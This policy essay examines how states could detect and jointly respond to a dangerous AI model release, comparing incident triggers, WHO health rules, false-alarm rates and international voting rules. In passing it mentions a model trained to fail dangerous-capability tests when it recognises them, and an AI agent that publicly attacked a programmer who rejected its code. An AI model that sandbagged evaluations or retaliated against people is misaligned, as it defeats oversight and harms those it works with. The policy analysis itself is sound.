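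That requires a red line, which in the original proposal is roughly the point at which AI systems begin to improve AI with little human help. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this line is too vague and may come too late, and that states need earlier lines they can monitor. A company might have AI write most of its code, then design most of its experiments, then choose which experiments to run. It is not obvious which of these stages should trigger a Chinese attack. According to Xinhua, American AI executives were publicly warning about self-improvement by September 2026, but a public warning does not establish a red line.

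Detection is just as difficult. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would struggle to observe one another's progress reliably. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are running a model for customers or training its successor. A breakthrough in method might leave no visible trace. A government could therefore miss the project it feared or bomb a harmless one.

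Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). A supporter can point out that governments live with vague red lines elsewhere, but with MAIM the two sides might disagree about whether anything had happened. The United States has never specified exactly what it would do if China attacked Taiwan, and that uncertainty may make Beijing more cautious, but it concerns the response to an invasion, which everyone would recognise.

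The remedies for these problems look much like an agreement. If Washington and Beijing published their red lines and let each other inspect data centres, they would have a joint threshold and a verification system, even without a treaty. MAIM might well explain why two rivals would accept such an arrangement, but it is less persuasive as an argument that they don't need one.

### The test case without joint authority

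If A is the United States, the company could have offered its model to the government under the June order. The NSA's tests measure this kind of cyber ability, so officials might have found the danger and used the clearinghouse to prepare American power companies. But the order would not have let anyone stop the company from publishing on Monday, and B might never have heard about the NSA's result. If B is the United States and A is another country, American officials could defend their own grid and prosecute anyone who used the model to break into it, but they would have no authority over A's company. C could still take the files down, but D could still host them.

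Resilience would help D more, because D could protect its grid without deciding whether A or B was right. Its power companies could disconnect control systems from the internet, download the model to look for weaknesses in their systems, and practise running the grid by hand. After hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by going to substations and closing the switches manually. But D would need to have trained its own engineers to do this before Monday. It would have had time if a closed model had shown the same ability the previous winter and somebody had told D.

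Deterrence would do almost nothing. MAIM applies to a state that is trying to gain decisive power over its rivals, but the company in A has only published a model that helps with attacks on grids. B could sabotage the company's data centre, but the copies in C and D would keep working, and A might retaliate. For this kind of danger, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely instead on a separate plan to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. That plan depends on tracking advanced chips and guarding the weights, but by Thursday the weights are already public.

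## What event should start a joint response

In the test case, governments learned of the danger three days after copies of the model began to spread. An earlier trigger would have helped them whether they had agreed to exchange warnings, hold meetings or enforce a treaty. But a trigger that comes before any harm depends on a prediction, and governments that rely on predictions will sometimes act against a harmless model. They can choose from four kinds of event as the trigger.

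| Trigger | Who sees it first | How early it comes | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | Testers at the developer or at an AI security institute | Before release, if testers have access | It flags some safe models and misses abilities that testers fail to draw out |
| Act of release | Anyone, if a company publishes openly; perhaps only the thief, if someone steals the weights | On the day copies start to spread | It treats every release alike, and most are harmless |
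| Incident | The developer, the victim or a security company | After something has gone wrong, sometimes before serious harm | It misses deliberate publication and intrusions that nobody notices |
| Confirmed harm | Victims, hospitals and police | Last | It rarely raises a false alarm but often comes too late |

A release is easy to observe when a company announces it, but governments can't tell from the release alone how dangerous the model is. If they met after every release by a leading developer, they might meet dozens of times a year and would soon send junior officials instead of senior ones. A planned release is more useful as a signal to start testing, and some treaty proposals use compute limits to choose which models to test.

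Incidents provide firmer evidence, and some happen early enough to be useful. A developer that catches an intruder copying its model's weights can warn governments before the intruder uses them. Confirmed harm is the hardest trigger to dispute, but someone must still show that the model contributed to it. If a cyberattack caused a blackout, engineers might find the malicious code within days but never learn whether its author had help from a model.

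### What European and Californian law counts as an incident

The EU AI Act recognises four categories of serious incident:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of the laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Almost all of these require harm to have occurred, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for "serious". A blackout that engineers repaired overnight might not count, because the disruption must be irreversible.

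Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models agree to report disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies one less reason to delay. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that these breaches include the theft of model weights. They also found that the Code has no separate channel for near misses. Regulators may learn of a near miss only from a report on a serious incident, and the final report can arrive up to 60 days after the developer has resolved that incident.

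California's SB 53 sets firmer numerical thresholds. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. However, one death or injury is enough to trigger a report if it results from the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control of a model.

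Suppose SB 53 applied in country A, and criminals used the company's new model to cut power to a hospital, where eight patients died. The company might not have to report anything. Eight deaths are far below the threshold of 50. SB 53 also counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, and these criminals planned the attack themselves. Theft of the model's weights could also require a report, but nobody stole them. If the company had trained the model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, reporting would be voluntary in any case. DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of that amount.

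Both laws also consider incidents one at a time. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the financial sector, instead requires banks to add together computer failures that share a root cause within a rolling six-month window, and judge the total. Suppose a bank with two million customers has three failures of the same payment software in four months, each affecting a different 40,000 people. None reaches DORA's threshold of 100,000 affected customers, but together they affect 120,000 and pass it. A similar rule for AI could cover a model that helped with many small attacks in different countries, provided somebody could see all the attacks and trace them to that model.

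### The eight steps of the Gomez framework

Gomez and colleagues designed a sequence of eight steps for an assessor to work through. The outcome is "escalate" (states coordinate), "alert" (states share information or offer help) or "discard".

1. **Cause.** The assessor decides whether an AI system helped to cause the incident, and records how confident that judgment is. A doubtful case stays in the process while investigators look for evidence.
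2. **Scope.** Many laws leave out military systems. The framework's written criteria leave out nothing.
3. **Immediate danger.** The incident escalates at once if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that they are contained, or if the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system.
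4. **Pattern.** The assessor looks for related incidents with a common root cause and adds up their harm. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar kind of use, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
5. **Severity.** The assessor places the harm in a category, such as physical injury, financial loss or damage to democratic norms, and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 in any category escalates the incident.
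6. **Spread.** Harm in two or more countries escalates the incident. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if it is irreversible or if another country must act to contain it. Other harm that is spreading across borders produces an alert.
7. **Permanent damage.** The incident escalates if irreversible harm in one country has consequences for others, even though it has stopped spreading.
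8. **Near miss.** An event that almost caused severe harm produces an alert if the same failure could affect other developers or countries. Anything else is discarded.

Step 3 matters most for a dangerous release because it doesn't require confirmed harm. It is based on the three conditions for acting early: little time to intervene, likely irreversible harm, and no single party that can see both the danger and the damage. Theft of a dangerous model's weights meets all three, and whoever suffers the harm may not know which model caused it.

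For irreversible harm, assessors start from the worst estimate that fits the first reports and lower it as they learn more. The reasoning comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who argued in 1974 that waiting has a value of its own when an action cannot be undone and its effects are uncertain, because the decision-maker can still choose differently after learning more. A company that delays publishing a model's weights can still publish them next month, but it cannot take them back after publishing them.

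Three careful assessors could reach three different results in the test case, depending on which wording they follow and how literally they read it. The company in A cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, so an assessor who read step 3 literally would escalate at once. The same reading would require escalating any incident involving an open-weight model, however trivial, which Gomez and colleagues presumably did not intend. An assessor who moved on to steps 5, 6 and 7 would find no harm to score. The detailed wording of step 8 requires a "closely averted incident", and nobody averted anything, so the assessor would discard the case. But the flowchart labels the same step "near miss / serious hazard", which would fit the model and produce an alert.

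### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents, and then varied the facts to see what would change the result. They were testing their own framework on cases they had chosen themselves, so the results are better evidence of where the questions are hard to answer than of how often the answers are right. Five cases escalated:

- State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries.
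- xAI's Grok generated sexualised images of people without their consent, including minors, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour.
- About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of risks such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, according to OpenAI's estimate.
- Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used AI to produce fake news articles and videos.
- A network linked to that campaign filled the internet with false stories so that AI developers would unknowingly train their models on them.

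Two cases ended as alerts. In one, security researchers found Moltbook's exposed database before any criminal used it. In the other, an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.

The assessors discarded three of the ten cases. The first was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India, where investigators had no public evidence that AI had helped. In the second, OpenAI had flagged a user's violent conversations but allegedly did not alert police before the user carried out a school shooting in British Columbia. The assessors did not treat AI as a cause of the shooting. The third was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets in Gaza with little human review, which Israel disputes. It would have been the most severe of the ten, but the assessors discarded it because it was military. This seems inconsistent with the framework's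 written criteria, which exclude no field. However, Gomez and Machado's shorter summary of the work, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, describes step 2 as a check that does exclude military use.

The preprint is also inconsistent about the Grok images. According to one passage, the severity score caught them once the assessors had added the images together. According to another, no category of harm reached level 4, and the case escalated because it had spread across borders. The scale could not give extra weight to harm to children. If researchers had trouble applying the scale at their desks, officials from two rival governments would probably have more trouble during an emergency.

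The test made little use of Step 3, since at least four of the five escalated cases went past it to the later steps. Gomez and colleagues reported that the ricin case would have escalated immediately if investigators had confirmed that a model helped produce the poison, but that was a variation they invented. The framework therefore did best on discrete, severe incidents that had already happened, and the part designed for early action is mostly untested.

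### Four faults in the design of triggers

The preprint identifies three faults that could make a reporting system miss serious incidents. The first is waiting for confirmed harm, as the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly do. The second is judging incidents separately when the harm comes from their number. The third is using a threshold that nobody can test quickly. For example, to decide whether an incident is an "infringement of obligations under Union law" protecting fundamental rights, a developer must know which obligations apply and what breaches them, and probably needs a lawyer. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes for such thresholds before an incident and rehearsing their use on real cases.

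A fourth fault, which the preprint identifies in its review of European rules, is relying on the developer to raise the alarm. Those rules let the developer judge whether a near miss matters, although it has the strongest commercial reason to decide that it doesn't. In the Russian campaign, even willing developers could hardly have raised the alarm, because three of the four linked incidents produced no meaningful signal in any AI company's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors connected the incidents months or years later, after the framework's 90-day window for linking them would have closed.

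Correcting these faults can create another problem. If a harm is continuous and global, as with psychological harm from chatbots, step 6 is always satisfied and no longer helps states decide when to respond. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud every month and escalate when losses rise well above the usual level. States could treat misuse of open weights in the same way, counting a sudden rise in attacks that use the copies as a new event, even though the copies themselves will always be available.

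### How the International Health Regulations raise an alarm

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations have the most developed trigger of this kind. They took effect in 2007 and cover 196 states. They define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that threatens other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. Health officials could argue for days over what is "extraordinary", so the Regulations also give them two tests that are easier to apply.

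The first is a short list of diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS, and human influenza caused by a new subtype. A government must report any case of these diseases and does not have to assess how serious the case is.

For other events, officials assess whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If at least two of these four criteria are met, the government must notify the WHO. The government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to report it, even if the cause is still unknown. The WHO can also follow up reports from other sources and ask the government concerned to verify them.

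The general test is necessary because a list contains only the dangers that its writers thought of. COVID-19 was new and so was not on the list, but it was plainly unusual and could spread. The Gomez framework has the same problem in the test case, because step 3 does not list help with attacks on power grids. The health questions, adapted to AI, would handle the case better. Copies have already reached C and D, and C has restricted the model, so two of the answers would be yes before anyone settles whether the danger is serious or new. But the questions would also catch many harmless models, because every popular open-weight model spreads internationally.

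After a notification, the WHO's director-general takes advice from a committee of outside experts and decides whether the event is an international emergency. If it is, the director-general issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers or keeping borders open. The Regulations define these as non-binding advice, and they lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them. A state that goes further and seriously disrupts international travel must give the WHO its reasons, but the WHO cannot overrule it.

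Governments must be able to detect an outbreak before they can report it, so each one tells the WHO every year how well it could respond, using 35 indicators. Gomez and colleagues note that nothing similar exists for AI. At step 6, their assessor has to judge whether the affected country can cope alone, but would currently have to guess whether D has any engineers who could help.

### What happened over Ebola and COVID-19

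The WHO publicly reported an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until 8 August. By then the disease had reached several countries and killed nearly 1,000 people, and it eventually killed more than 11,000. In 2015, the Associated Press reported on internal documents showing that senior officials had worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies. An independent panel that reviewed the WHO's performance, also in 2015, judged the delay unjustifiable.

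After the declaration, the WHO advised against general bans on travel and trade. According to the panel, nearly a quarter of member states introduced travel bans or other measures that the WHO had not called for. These measures made it harder to get medical staff and supplies into West Africa, and they punished the affected countries for reporting the disease. A government that expects such treatment has a reason to conceal its next outbreak. Country A would have a similar reason to conceal a worrying test result if its company faced bans abroad every time A reported one.

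The delay was shorter in January 2020. The expert committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree that the new coronavirus outbreak was an emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January, after the committee met again. By then there were about 7,800 confirmed cases, and the virus had reached 18 countries outside China. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the time of the first meeting.

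The lost week probably mattered less than what governments did afterwards. The committee had recommended no travel restrictions, but the United States announced the next day that it would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. The WHO had also urged countries to prepare to find cases, isolate patients and trace their contacts, but the 2021 panel found that many waited through February to see what would happen. An earlier declaration might not have changed this, because the Regulations did not require states to act on one. States could choose a better threshold for an AI trigger than the WHO's and still ignore the advice or delay acting once it was met.

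Amendments to the Regulations that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. It applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The new level may help governments distinguish the worst outbreaks from the rest, but it does little to make the first alarm come sooner because it sits above the existing level. Recommendations remain non-binding, and the United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

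### Red lines and the problem of measuring them

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures and 70 organisations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable bans on certain AI behaviours and uses. The organisers' examples included letting AI control nuclear launches, building systems that can copy themselves without human permission, and releasing cyberattack agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

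The last example comes close to the test case, but B's testers could not apply it as it stands. They would need to know how much of an attack the model must carry out, how often it must succeed, and against what defences. The Call's examples are prohibitions without measurable thresholds. Oil-importing states could more easily define an emergency trigger as a percentage fall in supply, because barrels are easy to count.

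Supporters can reply that the examples were only illustrations, and that governments usually agree on a prohibition before they agree on how to measure it. The health regulations use a vague phrase, "extraordinary event", and make it usable through four simpler questions. A red line could work the same way. States might agree to ban the release of any model that can disable a power grid, and let testers define that ability as, for instance, taking control of a replica substation in three of ten attempts with the model's safeguards removed.

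This is a good reply for a political declaration, but a joint response needs the second stage as well. Without it, A and B could both endorse the red line and still disagree about whether the model had crossed it. A could also challenge the figure of three in ten by calling the replica unrealistic, and a developer that knew the figure might train its model to fail eight times out of ten when it recognised the test. The Gomez framework leaves its threshold values open so that governments with different tolerance for risk can use the same steps. That makes the framework easier to adopt, but governments must still agree on the values later, which is the hardest part of the negotiation.

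### Why most early alarms could be false

Even with a precise threshold and a good test, most alarms could be false, because dangerous models may be rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers release 40 powerful models a year, one of which is dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. In an average year, the test would produce 0.9 true alarms (90 per cent of one model) and 1.95 false ones (5 per cent of 39 models), so about a third of its alarms would be true.

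A minister who heard that the test was "90 per cent accurate" might expect nine in ten alarms to be true, and might ignore the third alarm after two false ones in a row. A larger share of alarms would be true if dangerous models became more common. With four dangerous models among the 40, the same test would produce 3.6 true alarms and 1.8 false ones, so two-thirds would be true.

States could also have a second team test every model that the first team flags. The table assumes that the second test is as accurate as the first and that its errors are independent of the first test's.

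| | One test | Two tests, both positive |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms a year | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| False alarms a year | 1.95 | about 0.10 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 32% | 89% |
| Chance of missing a dangerous model | 10% | 19% |

The second test removes nearly all the false alarms but almost doubles the chance of missing a dangerous model, because a model now has to fail both tests to cause an alarm. The second test would remove fewer false alarms if the two teams made the same mistakes. If both used the same unrealistic replica of a substation, for example, and the second team repeated half of the first team's false alarms, only about 45 per cent of the confirmed alarms would be true.

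Suppose the second test also takes a week. If the company has not yet published the weights, the test delays release by a week, which would affect about two safe models a year. That is a fairly small burden, and much smaller than the automatic 60-day suspension that a rival could exploit. If the weights are already public, people can download them during that week. A second test is therefore most useful before release, but at that stage only the developer has the model, so an outside team needs the developer's permission or legal authority to examine it.

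States could avoid some of this trade-off by attaching different measures to a first positive test and a confirmed one. In the test case, B's finding on Thursday is a single positive test, which on the invented numbers has about a one-in-three chance of being right. That is high enough for D to warn its power companies and ask hosting sites to pause new downloads, but arguably too low for a lasting ban. If a second team confirmed the finding the following Thursday, D could order the files removed. If the team found nothing, the hosting sites could resume downloads the same day, and D's researchers would have waited a week for a harmless model.

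## Who decides, and whether one state can block the decision

D can pause downloads only on its own territory. For a pause to apply in every member state, the members must decide together, and the result may depend as much on the voting rule as on the evidence. In most international bodies, a measure goes ahead only if enough members vote for it. A few use a reverse vote, under which a measure goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it.

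The choice between requiring votes to approve a measure and requiring votes to block it matters most when many governments would rather not take sides. Abstentions make a measure harder to pass if it needs 21 votes in favour, but help it go ahead if opponents need 31 votes to stop it.

### Bodies that must approve a measure first

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or other binding measures only if at least nine of its 15 members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) votes against. A permanent member can use this veto even when its own conduct is at issue. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, 11 members voted for a resolution deploring the invasion and three abstained, but Russia vetoed it. Later that year the UN General Assembly decided to debate every veto, so a country is now expected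 to defend its vote in public, but the Assembly cannot overturn the veto.

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so country A could easily be a permanent member. It could then veto an order against its own company even if all 14 other members accepted the test results. A country without a veto would need a permanent member to cast one for it, and might well find one if the company had investors or large customers there.

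The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 gives no single state a veto over inspections. *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026) explains that any member could request an inspection to clarify whether a nuclear explosion had taken place. A council of 51 members would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 would have to vote in favour. An earlier draft required a simple majority of 26, but China insisted on a higher threshold. As a result, 22 council members could block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining.

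Once in the country, inspectors would send a progress report within 25 days and could carry on unless 26 members voted within 72 hours to end the inspection. Drilling for radioactive samples, the most intrusive step, would need separate approval from 26 members. The negotiators thus made an inspection hard to start and fairly hard to cut short.

Nobody has used these rules, because the treaty is not in force. It takes effect only after 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, have ratified it. Any one of them can therefore block the whole treaty, although no single state could veto an inspection under it. By September 2025, 187 states had signed and 178 had ratified, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2025), but nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing. The missing states included the United States and China, which had never ratified, and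 Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The treaty's monitoring stations are working even though the treaty has not taken effect. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs them, told a UN meeting that they had helped debunk rumours that nuclear tests had caused earthquakes in Iran. States could likewise let a network of AI testers start work before the treaty giving it formal powers takes effect.

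### Inspections that only three-quarters of a council can stop

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article gives members a much stronger right to inspect. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The director-general of the inspecting organisation checks that the request is complete and must give the suspected state at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive.

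The organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the suspected state may vote, so if both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members must agree.

The suspected state may shield equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons. The Council reviews each inspection afterwards, and if the accuser abused its right to request one, the Council considers whether the accuser should bear some of the cost. Both protections would be useful in an agreement on AI, because developers would fear losing their weights to foreign inspectors and governments would fear malicious requests. The Convention's timing would suit AI less well, because the suspected state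 can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Traces of a nerve agent may last that long, but an engineer could delete or move a model's weights in an afternoon.

No member has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A request is a public accusation, and an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser and make the suspect look innocent. The suspect may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. Governments have preferred less confrontational procedures. In October 2021, 45 members formally questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Under the Convention, Russia had ten days to answer. It responded with questions for some of those members, and none of the 45 requested an inspection.

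The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some states from cheating, but the organisation's investigators later found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018, when Syria was already a member. The 31-vote rule never blocked an inspection, because no government made the request that would have triggered the rule.

### The oil-sharing agreement of 1974

Oil-importing countries attached a reverse vote to a much more expensive measure, a compulsory cut in their own consumption. Arab producers restricted supplies in 1973, and the importers could not organise a joint response because it required unanimity. When they founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) the following year, they therefore had its staff, the Secretariat, make the determination, according to the IEA's own history. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* sets out the procedure.

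1. The Secretariat finds that the members as a group have lost, or can reasonably expect to lose, at least 7 per cent of their normal oil supply.
2. A committee of the members meets within 48 hours to check the data and reports within another 48.
3. The Governing Board, on which every member sits, meets within 48 hours of the report. It then has 48 hours to cancel the measures, reduce them or change their timing.
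4. If it does none of these, the members have 15 days to cut their consumption by 7 per cent and start sharing the available oil. If the loss is at least 12 per cent, they must cut by 10 per cent.

This takes at most 24 days, by the IEA's count. Cancelling the measures is difficult. The 2022 version of the agreement gives 30 countries three votes each and divides another 100 votes among them by oil use. Cancellation needs 60 per cent of the combined votes and 68 of the 90 votes that countries hold equally, so at least 23 countries must support it. The United States has 45 of the 190 votes but cannot cancel the measures alone, while any eight countries can block cancellation by withholding their votes. If the shortage affects a single country, cancellation needs the support of 27 countries, and any four can block it.

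In 1979, Sweden became the first country to ask for this protection, but did not get it. It reported a shortfall of more than 7 per cent after the revolution in Iran disrupted oil exports. The Secretariat had not made a finding, and without one a request goes to the Board, which must approve it by a majority. The Board found too little support for the request and sent the case back to the Secretariat, which blamed a hard winter, reduced Soviet deliveries, Swedish price controls and technical problems. The IEA reports that several oil companies offered to consider ways of helping and that the shortage soon eased, but the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *A Crisis of Oil Information* reports that the companies refused to send enough oil until Sweden relaxed its price controls.

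The Secretariat had some reason to hesitate. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concluded in 1981 that the data were too unreliable to show with confidence whether a 7 per cent shortage existed. But a British minister told Parliament that two members had temporarily passed that level without setting off oil sharing (Hansard, 1982). The IEA's executive director had also written to members in June 1980 that strikes, ordinary market fluctuations and short interruptions were not meant to count. Applying the numerical trigger therefore depended on an official's judgment.

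The reverse vote protects a measure only after someone has made the finding, so governments that cannot win the later vote have a strong reason to pressure whoever makes that finding. An official who knows that a finding will oblige many governments to ration fuel may also look for reasons to delay it. Testers at an international AI body would probably be similarly reluctant to report a positive result if one such result automatically removed a popular model from dozens of countries.

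### The move to flexible oil releases

The 1979 crisis raised prices steeply without causing a group shortage of 7 per cent. Instead of compulsory sharing, the members set a voluntary target of cutting demand by about 5 per cent. The GAO found that, apart from the United States and a few others, members had cut demand by only 2.6 per cent on average by the end of the year. The US State Department called that judgment unduly critical and put the group's savings in the last quarter at roughly 3.5 per cent.

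In 1984 the members added a more flexible system, which mainly uses government oil stocks. If a serious disruption threatens, the Board meets, the members consult, and each decides what it will contribute. According to the IEA's history, the newer system requires a political decision and so lacks the original's "fail-safe" feature. The compulsory procedure still exists for the worst shortages.

Governments have found the flexible system much easier to use. The IEA (2026) lists releases in 1991, 2005, 2011, 2022 (twice) and 2026. The latest came after war broke out in the Middle East on 28 February, cutting exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their previous level. On 11 March all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, the largest amount in the agency's history.

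The members took 11 days to reach a unanimous decision, but carrying it out took much longer. Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026) reports that each country could choose its own timing, and that about 100 million barrels had still not reached the market on 7 October, nearly seven months after the decision, when members agreed to speed up.

Unanimity was possible in March because every importing country wanted cheaper oil and could contribute something it already owned. In the test case, B would gain from a pause, but A's company would bear the losses. A unanimity rule would let A block the pause.

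### How sanctions on Iran returned

The Security Council adopted a reverse vote for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The negotiators expected that Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so Resolution 2231 included a procedure known as snapback. Any government still taking part in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The Council would then have 30 days to vote on continuing the relief, and the vote would need nine votes in favour and no veto to pass (RFE/RL, 2025). If it failed, the old sanctions would return.

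- On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany gave notice.
- On 19 September, the Council voted on continuing the relief. Four members were in favour, nine against, and two abstained, according to Mishra (2025).
- On 26 September, it rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the deadline by six months, with the same totals, as Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reported.
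- On the evening of 27 September in New York, the sanctions returned.

Under the ordinary voting rule, the same governments would have kept the sanctions lifted. A proposal to restore them might have won the nine votes it needed, but Russia and China could have vetoed it. Under snapback, a veto could only end the relief, so Britain, France or the United States could each have forced the sanctions back even if the other 14 members had wanted the relief to continue. The Council never voted on whether Iran had broken the deal, because the three European governments decided that themselves.

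Because one participant had so much power, states argued over who counted as one. The United States tried to start the procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disputed its right to do so, and the Council took no action. In 2025 Russia and China argued that the three European governments had broken their own promises and skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. On 18 October, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire, Russia and China joined Iran in a letter declaring that the resolution had ended and that the sanctions had no legal force.

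The rule overcame the vetoes of Russia and China but could not make them accept the result. They are among the countries best able to sell Iran the weapons the sanctions forbid. The Council's sanctions committees also normally work by consensus, so the two countries can obstruct the supervision of sanctions they refuse to recognise. An AI agreement with a reverse vote could likewise leave the United States or China formally bound by a decision it considered illegitimate.

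### Illustration: two votes in a 41-member council

Suppose a council of 41 members, five with vetoes, must decide whether to suspend distribution of a model. The numbers are invented, except for the 31 votes needed to stop a measure, which follow the Chemical Weapons Convention.

In the first case, two teams of testers have confirmed that the model is dangerous. Twenty-four members support a suspension, five abstain, and 12 oppose it, including the developer's home country, which holds a veto. In the second case, a rival government has reported one positive test that other experts consider poor. Nine members support a suspension, seven abstain, and 25 oppose it.

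| Rule | First case: 24 for, 12 against, 5 abstaining | Second case: 9 for, 25 against, 7 abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 21 votes in favour and no veto | One veto defeats the suspension | The suspension fails by 12 votes |
| 21 votes in favour, with no right of veto | The suspension passes with 3 votes to spare | The suspension fails by 12 votes |
| Reverse vote, with 31 needed to stop | The suspension goes ahead, as opponents are 19 votes short | The suspension goes ahead, as opponents are 6 votes short |

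In the first case, the veto protects the developer's home country despite strong evidence and a two-to-one majority for action. In the second case, the reverse vote suspends a probably harmless model, although nearly three times as many members oppose the suspension as support it. Six of the seven abstaining members could have stopped the suspension by voting against it. Governments that abstain to avoid offending anyone can therefore let through a measure that few members support.

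A simple majority produces the sensible result in both cases, but only because the governments in this example mostly followed the evidence and voted promptly. Suppose the vote in the first case took place within 12 hours, and eight of the 24 supporters had to abstain because their ministers had not yet sent instructions. With 16 votes in favour, the suspension would fail, but it would still go ahead under the reverse vote. A majority can also be wrong for political reasons, for instance if a powerful country threatens to cut aid to members that vote against its company.

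### The European Union's powers over models

The EU's AI Act puts the European Commission, the Union's executive, in charge of supervising the providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission can withdraw a model without a vote by member states, and no member government can veto its decisions.

The process can start with the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give reasons for the alert, but it does not have to show that the model has already harmed anyone.

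Under Article 92, the AI Office can then evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to help and can request access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one may face a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

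These powers have applied to providers since 2 August 2026, although companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission appears not to have ordered a withdrawal or fined a provider under them so far. We can therefore learn from the Act what states were willing to agree to, but little about how fast the Commission would act. The Act sets no deadline for moving from an alert to a withdrawal, and the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, so the process could take too long in an emergency.

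Suppose A, B, C and D all belonged to the EU. The panel could raise an alert about the model based on B's test, and the Commission could ask the company to withdraw it throughout the EU. A could argue on the company's behalf but could not block the request. The company could sue in the EU's courts, which can suspend a decision while they consider it. Judges would provide some of the protection against mistakes that a veto provides elsewhere, but they would rule on the law and the evidence, regardless of the company's home country.

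European states accepted this partly because they already shared a market and a court. The United States and China share neither, and an American president would be unlikely to let a foreign commission recall an American model. The Commission can still use these powers against an American or Chinese company that offers a model in the EU, so a company that wants European customers has a reason to comply even if its own government objects.

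### Different rules for a pause and a ban

A reverse vote suits a measure that is urgent, short and easy to undo, such as a week's pause in downloads. The earlier invented example had roughly two false alarms a year. If each led to a permanent ban that only 31 votes could lift, about ten harmless models would be off the market after five years. Members should therefore have to approve a lasting ban by vote, and vote again to renew it.

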